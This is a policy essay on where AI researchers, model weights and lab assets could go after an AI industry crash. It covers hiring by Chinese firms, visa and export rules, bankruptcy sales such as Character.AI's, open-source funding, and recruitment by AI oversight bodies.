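Chinese companies have hired several senior researchers from American frontier labs since the start of 2025. The best known appear to have left good jobs by choice. There seems to be no publicly known case of a Chinese firm hiring a researcher whom an American frontier lab had laid off, although some people may have moved without announcing it. These hires show what Chinese firms want from such recruits, but not how many displaced researchers would join them after a crash.

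### Senior researchers who moved to China

In early 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google after 17 years to join ByteDance, TikTok's owner. He had been a vice president at Google and one of the main researchers behind its Gemini models. At ByteDance, he took charge of Seed, the team that builds the company's models. *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* (Osawa and Victor) described him as one of ByteDance's most significant outside hires in AI.

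Yao Shunyu, who worked on AI agents at OpenAI, left for Tencent that September. Chinese media guessed that Tencent was paying him more than 100 million yuan (about $14m), but the company called this a rumour, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*. He became Tencent's chief AI scientist and head of its language-model and AI infrastructure departments. Tian Yonglong, a former OpenAI colleague who had also worked at Google DeepMind, has since joined him, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*. In Italy, too, firms were more likely to hire displaced inventors who had worked with someone already on their staff.

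Researchers also return to American companies. Qiao Siyuan followed Wu from Google to ByteDance, then left for Meta before the end of 2025, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang Lu, who had joined ByteDance from Google in 2024 to lead research on AI video, went to Apple. Both had time to teach colleagues in China some of what they knew, and could then take knowledge of ByteDance's methods to its American rivals.

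Some researchers can join a Chinese company without leaving California. Zhang (2025) reported that ByteDance had several AI teams in the United States working with colleagues in China and Singapore, and that Alibaba was hiring AI researchers in Sunnyvale. An investment adviser told Zhang that Chinese companies often offered researchers in Silicon Valley more than they earned at firms like Meta. These jobs would be easy to take for a displaced researcher with a house and children in California, and studies that count people who move to China would not include them.

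### How many researchers go back

Most Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed there. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 people with undergraduate degrees from China who, in 2019, were at American institutions and had a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who returned to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

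Even a few returnees can matter a great deal. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors. One founder was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models. But he started it in 2023, so he brought home excellent research training but not the methods American labs use today.

Younger people may be more likely to return to China, since they have less to give up at the start of their careers. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas said that about 30% of the AI researchers around them had gone back, though this is only one student's impression.

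China now depends less on returnees because more of its researchers never leave. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covered more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It found 41% working in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% in the United States, down from 46%. Of those with first degrees from China, 69% worked there, up from 57%. The United States still gained 2,145 more researchers than it lost, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

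The study also found 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China, a ratio repeated in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The ratio shows that few Americans work in China, but it doesn't include Chinese researchers who went home. Conference papers are also an imperfect guide to frontier know-how, because the leading labs publish little of it. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, which may partly reflect greater secrecy at Google.

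DeepSeek's staff show how far a Chinese lab can get with people trained at home. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution published an analysis of the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers. They could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had some American affiliation, and most now worked in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston 2025), an earlier study of 223 authors, found that 63% of those with American ties had spent just one year in the country. An affiliation could also be with a university, so very few of DeepSeek's authors are likely to have learned to train large models at an American frontier lab.

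Johnston and Zegart treat these returnees as evidence that America is failing to keep people it trains. About 70% of the authors in their sample who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. But the sample consisted of people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so a large majority was bound to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America, so their estimate of how many leave is better.

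### How a layoff could change the decision

Many foreign researchers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which ties them to an employer. If they lose their job, they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. Citizens and permanent residents have no such deadline. A crash would therefore put more pressure on recent graduates than on senior staff with green cards.

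When Meta cut staff in October 2025, it ended the affected jobs on 21 November after a month's notice and paid at least 16 weeks' severance, according to R&D World. The severance would have lasted until mid-March, but it did not extend the 60-day visa deadline, so a researcher on an H-1B had until about 20 January to find a new sponsor. This was probably manageable for good researchers because other labs were hiring. When Yuandong Tian posted that he had lost his job at Meta, many companies replied with offers, according to Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up*. If several labs cut staff in the same month, 60 days could be too short even for an excellent researcher.

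Leaving the country can also be hard to reverse. In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B petitions for people abroad. It did not apply to most people already in the country who changed employers. A researcher who went home to wait out a slump would have cost an American employer much more to hire than one who had stayed.

Foreign labs would not want most of the people whom technology companies lay off. When Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in 2026, official filings described 4,665 of them. 纯钧 (2026) reported in *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* that these included more than 1,400 managers, nearly 1,000 software engineers and 419 data scientists. Few of these people are likely to have designed a large training run.

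Chinese researchers in America had reasons to leave before anyone feared a crash. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays since 2018, border searches of researchers' phones and laptops, and spying prosecutions that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of Chinese university researchers felt racially profiled by the US government. But someone who is unhappy with an American employer may join another one instead of leaving the country. In 2025 a second researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic, partly because it had called China an "adversarial nation", and joined Google DeepMind.

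Shenzhen offers returning founders up to one million yuan (about $150,000), and Beijing's Yizhuang district offers them housing, offices and promises of capital, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg article. The Shenzhen grant would pay for less than 3% of the computing that DeepSeek used to train V3, so it could help someone start an AI business but not a frontier lab. Family may matter more than these incentives. One researcher who studied at MIT and joined the Chinese lab Zhipu said he had gone home for his wife. A layoff could lead such researchers to return sooner by removing the job that kept them in America.

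Pay is a weaker attraction. Top AI specialists in China earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.78m) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That is far below the packages of $200m or more that Meta reportedly offered in 2025, though those were spread over several years and went to very few people. A crash that cut American pay would narrow the gap.

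Beijing's own controls may deter researchers from returning to China to work on advanced models, because they risk being unable to leave again. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. China has also blocked Meta's $2bn purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, according to DoNews.

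These barriers probably affect ordinary engineers most. An analyst named Li at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies expects famous researchers to keep moving between the US and China while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said in a report by the broadcaster CNA, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). If Li is right, China would have trouble hiring the people who know how to keep a training run going. Mass layoffs could counter this, because laid-off mid-career engineers on visas would have 60 days to find a new job.

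### What export law covers

American export law applies to information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company needs a licence to pass certain technical knowledge to certain countries, whether in a file or in conversation. Even within the United States, if an employer shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen who is not a permanent resident, this counts as a "deemed export" to China.

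Most training know-how falls outside these rules. They cover technology on an official list, which has mostly not included methods for training language models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule adding the weights (the trained parameters) of the most powerful unreleased models, but not the knowledge of how to produce them. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Published information is exempt, as is most university research that the researchers intend to publish.

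The regulations also require "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the country) to get a licence before helping China with weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence or the most advanced chip-making. When the chip-making rule took effect in October 2022, American engineers at Chinese chip companies stopped work within days. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that helping a Chinese company train an AI model could also require a licence, but only if the person knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American could normally improve Alibaba's shopping assistant without one. A Chinese citizen who gave up her American visa and moved to Beijing would no longer be a US person.

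Prosecutors can still act when someone takes documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding, whom Google had not laid off, had copied files about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a company in China.

The government could close part of the gap by adding training methods to the list, but American labs would then need licences for many of their Chinese staff. In the 2019 conference data, 27% of researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China. Some of these researchers would probably lose their jobs or leave, taking what they already knew with them.

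### Europe, the Gulf and other allies

Moves to allied countries are less well documented, partly because governments there and in the United States worry less about such moves. The clearest recent cases are founders who had not been laid off. Yann LeCun based his new company in Paris after leaving Meta, and David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, founded one in London.

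In July 2023, after the first wave of American technology layoffs, Canada offered three-year work permits to 10,000 people who held H-1B visas in the United States. Applicants filled every place within two days. Many still had jobs and may have wanted a fallback, so the applications don't show how many people moved. But the response suggests that foreign workers in America will quickly look to a nearby ally if it makes entry easy.

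Europe has trouble keeping its top AI researchers. In the Carnegie study, only 60% of top AI researchers from Europe still worked there, compared with 77% for South Korea and 89% for the United States. Singapore improved, with two universities among the world's top 20 institutions for AI talent.

The Gulf states could have more use for displaced researchers than Europe or China. Abu Dhabi is building one of the world's largest data-centre campuses and has plenty of money, but it has few experienced researchers of its own. Its AI university opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025, so it can hire researchers there without requiring them to move to Abu Dhabi. No study seems to have counted how many researchers from frontier labs have taken such jobs.

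American officials may worry less about these countries because most are allies or rely on American chips. But know-how can spread beyond the first country it reaches, because a researcher in Paris or Abu Dhabi can move again and a lab there may publish its methods.

### Whether China is short of people or chips

A wave of displaced American researchers could quickly make Chinese labs more capable if those labs are mainly short of people, but if they are short of chips, most of the researchers would have too little to work with. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) argues that countries, like firms, gain an advantage from talent only when their institutions can use it.

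China's shortage of computing power is severe. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A team using the whole Chinese site would need methods about 14 times as efficient (1 ÷ 0.07) to train the same model as quickly as a team using all of Colossus 2. The comparison covers only these two sites, and Chinese companies can also use other data centres. Even so, a few recruits are unlikely to bring a 14-fold improvement in efficiency.

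Chinese labs have made up for some of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

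The forecast is useful evidence because Moonshot would have the same researchers with or without the foreign chips. If the forecast is right, chips rather than researchers limit its pace. But a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to exaggerate the damage, and Moonshot's engineers might find ways to manage with fewer chips, as DeepSeek's did.

Some Chinese founders have given up their start-ups and joined large companies for steady pay and plenty of computing power, according to 凤凰网. Even at Meta, teams clashed over limited computing power, according to former researcher Yuandong Tian in The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025).

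ByteDance provides part of the evidence that hired researchers bring know-how with them. In March 2026 its best model scored 1,464 on Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models, and Anthropic's best scored 1,503 (The Next Web, 2026). A 39-point gap means that users would choose Anthropic's model about 56% of the time. ByteDance came this close roughly a year after hiring Wu, but it already had a large research team and more computing power than most Chinese rivals, so nobody can tell how much he contributed to this progress.

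Chinese firms also still pay for experienced leaders, which they would be unlikely to do if people made no difference. ChinaTechNews reported that about 30 engineers moved from ByteDance's Seed team to Tencent in the past year. This suggests that Tencent can find much of what it needs at a domestic rival, without American layoffs.

A displaced researcher would help a leading Chinese lab most if she knew how to save computing power or how to run a large cluster the lab was about to get.

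### Whether an American crash would favour China

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain from a crash in the long run. If investors lost faith in American AI companies, those firms would have to cut staff and raise prices. Many would turn to defence contracts and wealthier customers. Chinese companies, which have state funding and cheaper open models, would then take over markets in developing countries. Once a country had built its services on Chinese AI, switching would be expensive, and Chinese systems could become the standard across much of the world.

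Some evidence supports this. Private investment in AI is 23 times as large in the United States as in China, yet the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than three percentage points in March 2026, The Next Web reported. China would have less investment to lose in a shakeout, and its labs have stayed close on smaller budgets. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, adds that cheap open models help Chinese firms put AI into factories and robots. The data they collect there could improve later models in ways American labs would find hard to copy.

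However, Chatham House assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, and they kept improving rapidly through 2026. American labs' revenue has also grown greatly since then, which makes a general retreat from ordinary customers less likely. After a crash, a glut of cheap chips might even let the labs lower their prices instead of raising them.

Chinese AI firms are also less protected from a downturn than the argument implies. Only about a dozen can still afford to train large models from scratch, according to a recruiter quoted by an outlet that ChinaTechNews cites. Moonshot has applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, where a worldwide fall in technology stocks would hurt it too. State money could keep some labs running, but it could not easily buy them the Nvidia chips that American rules restrict.

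Layoffs are only a passing point in the Chatham House argument, which does not depend on researchers moving to China. Chinese companies could win customers from weakened American rivals without hiring any of their staff. If they did hire former employees of those rivals, the November chip rule would limit the computing power available to the recruits.

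## Open-source efforts and the assets of failed labs

A foreign company can also benefit from an American lab's know-how without hiring anyone if the lab publishes its model. Open-source AI projects let anyone download a model's weights, and some publish the training code and data too. A lab's failure could help these projects if its staff joined or founded one, if the lab released its models before closing, or if a buyer acquired its weights, code and data and released them.

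### From Stability AI to Black Forest Labs

The best-known case of staff leaving a struggling company to found an open lab involves Stability AI, the London company that released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model makes pictures from written descriptions. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and others had developed the method at a German university and the start-up Runway, and Stability AI paid for the computing. Several of these researchers then joined Stability AI.

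Stability AI gave away its most popular product and never earned enough from anything else to cover its costs. According to press reports, it lost more than $30m in the first quarter of 2024 on revenue of less than $5m, and owed close to $100m to cloud companies and other suppliers. Rombach and Blattmann left that March, as did the chief executive, and the company laid off about a tenth of its staff in April. In August Rombach's group announced a new company, Black Forest Labs, with $31m from investors and a family of image models called FLUX.1. Anyone could download two of the three versions, though only one of those was free for commercial use. The most capable version was available only as a paid service.

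The group took about five months to go from resigning to releasing a leading open model. Its core members had worked together since university, so they avoided much of the loss of know-how that scattered teams suffer. Image models are also fairly small. FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in the largest Llama 3 model. A team leaving a failed language-model lab would therefore need far more money and chips to release a leading model.

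Black Forest Labs probably added less to open AI than its success suggests, because its founders were already putting their know-how into open models at Stability AI. Stability AI kept publishing weights after they left, although users complained that its next model drew badly distorted bodies. Researchers from a lab that keeps its best models private would add more by founding an open one. Thinking Machines is closer to that case, though its founders had not left a failing company.

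Layoffs have produced open projects on a smaller scale. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, cut about 250 jobs in August 2020 and wound down its speech research. Some of its speech engineers founded Coqui to continue the work. In 2023 Coqui released XTTS, a model that can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording, but the company closed in January 2024. Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss institute, have kept the code working. However, the model's licence allowed only non-commercial use, and after Coqui closed, nobody was left to sell commercial licences.

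### Giving models away before the end

The most successful open-source rescue of a failed company's product, the 3D animation program Blender, predates modern AI. When the Dutch company behind it closed in 2002, its investors agreed to release the code for €100,000, which users raised in seven weeks. The makers of *Flow*, which won the 2025 Oscar for best animated film, used Blender.

Frontier weights would be harder to release publicly, because creditors would want to sell them. In an American bankruptcy, the managers have a duty to get as much as they can for creditors, and they would need the court's permission to give away something so valuable. They could publish the weights before filing, but creditors can ask a court to reverse gifts that an insolvent company made in the previous two years. A court could punish the managers, but it could not retrieve every copy. After Runway deleted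 its download page for one version of Stable Diffusion in 2024, other people posted copies.

A company can also publish its methods. In December 2025, after Character.AI had stopped training its own large models from scratch, it described several techniques its training team had used. One, invented by its co-founder Noam Shazeer, compresses each number that chips exchange during training to about six bits. Rivals might otherwise have had to hire Shazeer or one of his colleagues to learn this.

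### How an American bankruptcy sale works

A large American company that fails usually files under chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets its managers keep running it under court supervision. They can sell its assets under section 363. They often agree on terms with one buyer first, known as the stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum price. Other bidders inspect the assets, usually after promising confidentiality, and an auction follows. The company can choose an offer that is "higher or otherwise better", so it may turn down the highest bid if another is more likely to go through. Creditors and regulators can object, and a judge decides whether to approve the sale.

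The buyer normally takes the assets "free and clear", which means most debts and legal claims stay with the old company. This attracts buyers who would never take on the whole business. They can buy models, code, data, patents, trade secrets and the brand, but not the staff, who are free to work elsewhere.

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) warns that doubts about what a bankrupt company owns can complicate a sale of its AI assets. A lab may have trained its model on data licensed only for its own use, or built it on another company's open-weight model. A buyer will generally get no better rights to that material than the lab had.

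A sale doesn't make trade secrets public, because the court can seal documents that describe them. An open-source group that wanted to publish a failed lab's training methods would have to buy the secrets or get the new owner's permission. It might also have to bid against rich competitors. PPC Land (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google won an auction for the bankrupt Spirit Airlines' data, with customers' identities removed, for $10m.

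### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how a company's people and assets can be separated. Its founders left for Google in August 2024, and about a year later the company was discussing a sale or new funding, according to Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*. By autumn 2026 it was losing $8m to $9m a month and faced lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves.

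Disney hired most of Character.AI's remaining staff before it bid for any technology. Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, joined Disney as chief technology officer ten days before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026) reported that 66 of the company's roughly 86 staff were moving to Disney, which planned to spend about $180m on them over three years. Disney also offered $20m for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology. According to a Wired report summarised in *Disney Wants Character.AI’s Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026), Disney had asked Character.AI to go bankrupt so that Disney could get the technology without the lawsuits.

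State attorneys general complained that Disney's hiring had disadvantaged other bidders, and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog objected too. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the protection Disney and its recruits had negotiated against legal claims, according to Stenlund's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (2026).

The chatbot platform went to a separate buyer. On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company registered the day before, as the opening bidder at $10m. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but that the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

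The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of Character.AI's assets because it would include users' private chats without safeguards. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found that the company's 48-page draft contract for buyers included none of the nine conditions an earlier group of states had proposed to protect the data.

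Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The table combines the results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) with Lang's staff figures. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

| What changed hands | Who gets it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of about 86 staff | Disney | About $180m over three years |
| Non-exclusive licence to some technology, and some legal claims | Disney | $20m |
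| Brand, website, apps, AI models, and adults' accounts and chats | Smirks and Pangs | Over $32m, partly in cash |

Smirks and Pangs will not get the accounts of users under 18 or the data linked to them, but it will get any models that Character.AI had already trained on those users' chats. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should first find out how the company built its models and whether it had any right to the data. American regulators have sometimes made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data, so a buyer of a failed lab's weights could lose them later.

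Disney's budget for the staff is more than three times the two winning bids combined. These figures are an imperfect comparison of what people and technology are worth, because the $180m pays for three years of future work, while the $20m buys a licence that others can also obtain. The models might also have sold for more if the staff had come with them. Still, the buyer of the models gets few of the people who know how they work.

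According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), Disney's licence covers training and safety code but not finished models or user data. If so, Disney has code and experienced people who can use it, and the platform's new owner has finished models but needs engineers.

None of this looks likely to help open-source AI, since Smirks and Pangs plans to run the chatbot as a business. The models also probably contain little frontier know-how, because after its founders left, Character.AI had relied on models released by others.

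### Whether anyone can block a sale on security grounds

If the buyer of an American business is foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury leads, can review the sale for security risks. The president can block the sale on the committee's advice. A 2018 law confirmed that the committee can review purchases from bankrupt companies.

The committee had reviewed such sales before. When the American battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese car-parts company Wanxiang won most of it at auction for about $257m. An American company bought A123's military and government business separately, and the committee cleared Wanxiang's purchase in January 2013. A failed AI lab would be harder to divide this way, because the same model can write shopping advice and help with military planning.

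The committee's powers have gaps on AI. They cover purchases of businesses, so a foreign lab that obtained only a licence like Disney's would probably avoid review. Export controls could still apply, but they mostly don't cover training methods. Reviewers also need to know who is behind a bidder, which was not obvious with Smirks and Pangs.

No equivalent committee reviews sales to American buyers for security risks, although government departments can object in the bankruptcy court. An American buyer could therefore acquire a failed lab's weights and publish them. Anyone abroad could then download them, including companies that the committee would not have allowed to buy the lab.

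### What weights allow without their makers

People who have a model's weights can run the model on their own chips, without the original company's permission or help. They can also train it further for a fraction of the original training cost. In March 2023, for example, Stanford researchers trained the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100.

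Building a better model from scratch is much harder, because nobody can reliably work out from the weights which data the lab chose or discarded, or which experiments failed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore requires more than weights in its 2024 definition of open-source AI. Developers must also release the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Most open-weight models don't meet this definition.

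LLaMA's history shows the difference between having a model's weights and having the people who built it. Thousands of developers adapted the model after its weights leaked online in 2023. Two of the researchers who built it co-founded Mistral, which that September released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's newer 13-billion-parameter one on every test the company reported. Mistral also had money and chips that most of the developers adapting LLaMA lacked, so its founders' know-how doesn't fully explain the result.

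Weights can still give a skilled team a head start on a larger model. In December 2023 the South Korean company Upstage took two copies of Mistral's 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them. After more training, the resulting 48-layer model did better than the original on standard tests. But Upstage already had engineers who could train language models. A buyer without such engineers could keep running a failed lab's model for years while competitors overtook it.

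### Who pays for open models

A crash could also remove the companies that pay for new open models. They don't all have the same reasons to publish, and some are much more exposed to a fall in investment than others:

- Meta paid for Llama out of its advertising profits. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business. A year later he said that Meta would be careful about what it released.
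- Alibaba and Nvidia can profit when other people use their open models, because Alibaba rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips.
- DeepSeek began with money from a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer.
- Mistral, Moonshot and Thinking Machines depend heavily on outside investors.
- Governments and charities pay for some fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its data and code as well as its weights. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152m over five years.

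Start-ups would probably have to cut back first. A shortage of money can make a company less open even before it fails. In December 2023, a few months before its financial crisis became public, Stability AI began charging businesses to use its newest models. A weak company might instead publish a model to attract customers it could not win otherwise. Companies with profits from other products could keep publishing, but their shareholders might ask why they were giving away something so expensive.

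Public and charitable funding depends less on the stock market, but there is far less of it. The Allen Institute's grant is about $30m a year, less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024. Cheap chips after a crash would let public money buy more computing. In 2022 a group of more than 1,000 researchers trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer in about three and a half months. A similar group that hired engineers who had lost their jobs at frontier labs could train a much better model, provided the government kept paying.

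A crash would probably slow the release of new open models more than displaced staff could speed it up, because someone has to pay for each new model. Thousands of people could still use or adapt the old ones. If American investors withdrew while Alibaba and DeepSeek kept releasing open models, displaced American engineers who wanted to work on them might find that the best-funded projects were Chinese.

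## What safety research and oversight bodies gain or lose

Displaced researchers could also work for the government institutes, regulators and non-profit evaluators that check AI companies. These bodies test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards work. They need people who know how labs train models, but labs pay far more. If a downturn stops labs from bidding for researchers, these bodies' modest salaries might become more attractive, especially if the jobs seem secure. It is too early to test this argument on AI, but it can be tested on banking and teaching, which have been through several recessions.

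### Bank regulators in good times and bad

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for an American bank regulator. For each year from 1988 to 2013, they scored a person +1 for moving from the private sector to a regulator, −1 for moving the other way and 0 for staying put. The average score is the net flow into regulation.

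The net flow rose in all three recessions of the period. Around a recession it was about two percentage points higher, an increase as large as the average net flow over the whole period. It was also higher in states where more banks were failing or losing money on bad loans, so it depended on the health of the regulated industry as well as the wider economy.

Most of regulators' early gain came from fewer people leaving. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, moves from regulators to the private sector fell by 1.35 percentage points around recessions, while moves to regulators rose by only 0.15 points. Regulators recruited many more people after 2008, but Lucca and colleagues attribute this largely to the new banking rules Congress passed in 2010, which regulators had to enforce.

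If AI is similar to finance, a downturn would mainly help oversight bodies keep the experts they already have. To hire many displaced researchers, they would also need government funding for new posts. Governments funded such posts after 2008 because the banks had caused the crisis, but a fall in AI shares would not by itself show that AI models were dangerous.

The study also suggests that recruits might not stay long. About 88% of people who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. The most educated left soonest. These figures are a rough guide to how long expert examiners stay, because the sample includes anyone who had worked for a regulator in any job. More than half of the CVs came from the Federal Reserve, which also employs economists and many other staff who never inspect a bank.

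A study of banking regulators found that slightly more of them left for banks when enforcement was strict. This is evidence against the idea that regulators mainly go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, a common worry about officials who come from industry and hope to return. If that were the main pattern, fewer should have left when enforcement was strict. The researchers think that people may join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. They concede that the test is not conclusive, since individual favours might not show up in the totals.

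### Teachers hired in recessions

A downturn could also bring in better people, even if it didn't bring in more. *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (Nagler, Piopiunik and West, 2019) tested this on more than 30,000 teachers in Florida's public schools. It measured each teacher by how much pupils' test scores improved compared with what the pupils' earlier scores and circumstances predicted, then compared teachers who had started their careers during a recession with those who had started in better times.

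Teachers who started during a recession were about 0.1 standard deviations better at teaching maths than other teachers, and about 0.05 better at teaching reading. The difference is small, but most of them would have become teachers anyway. If only a tenth chose teaching because of the recession, that tenth must account for the whole difference, so they would be about one standard deviation better at teaching maths than the teachers they displaced (0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1).

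The explanation is that schools need roughly the same number of teachers every year, even when other employers cut back, so some capable people who would have earned more elsewhere choose teaching. The effect was weakest for people who started teaching before age 25 and stronger for those who started later, often after other work. This is encouraging for AI, since displaced researchers would also be changing careers. Nagler and colleagues also cite research showing that people who finished economics doctorates in recessions were more productive as academics.

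However, the result is based on only a few recessions. Teachers who started in the slump of 1980 to 1982 were no better than average, and most of the benefit came from later downturns. Teachers who started in recessions were also more likely to leave teaching during the years of the study. People who take a public job because they lack better options may leave when the job market improves.

The pay gap in AI is also much wider than in teaching. A researcher earning $1m a year would take a pay cut of about 80% to work for the British government at $195,000, close to its top rate for technical staff. Employees of bankrupt companies lost only 10% of their earnings, on average, in the year of the filing. Even if a crash halved pay at AI labs, the best researchers could still earn several times a government salary, and if the downturn were confined to AI, they could also move to finance. Oversight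 bodies are therefore likely to gain more from junior and mid-level staff than from top researchers, because junior and mid-level pay is closer to what these bodies can offer.

### Three government bodies and what they can offer

Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a body to examine advanced models, but these bodies differ greatly in their ability to hire.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
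|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Roughly 100 | Described as "tiny" | More than 140, of whom over 40 work on AI safety |
| Pay or budget | Up to £145,000 a year for most staff | $10m a year for the whole centre | $55,000 to $120,000 in past job adverts, lightly taxed |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand information and impose penalties |

Britain's AI Security Institute already attracts people from the AI labs. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that many of its staff had turned down or left multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty". Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, according to the institute, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2026 the institute was the only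 government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The institute published its findings on the model within a week.

These people joined during a boom, mostly because they thought the work mattered. A downturn would do little to attract more like them, but it could bring in people who care about the work and could not justify the pay cut before. The institute is also well placed to choose among these candidates because its leaders know many people at the labs. Italian manufacturers relied on similar ties, recruiting displaced inventors mainly when someone on their staff had worked with them.

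The US centre is much weaker than its British counterpart. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10m a year, about an eighth of the British body's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15m and argued that even that was too little to bring frontier expertise into government.

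At $250,000 per person for salary, benefits and office costs, $10m would pay for 40 people and nothing else. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025 alone. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in Congress would give the centre $20m a year, and that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100m. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers at a July 2026 hearing that the people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for short periods of government service.

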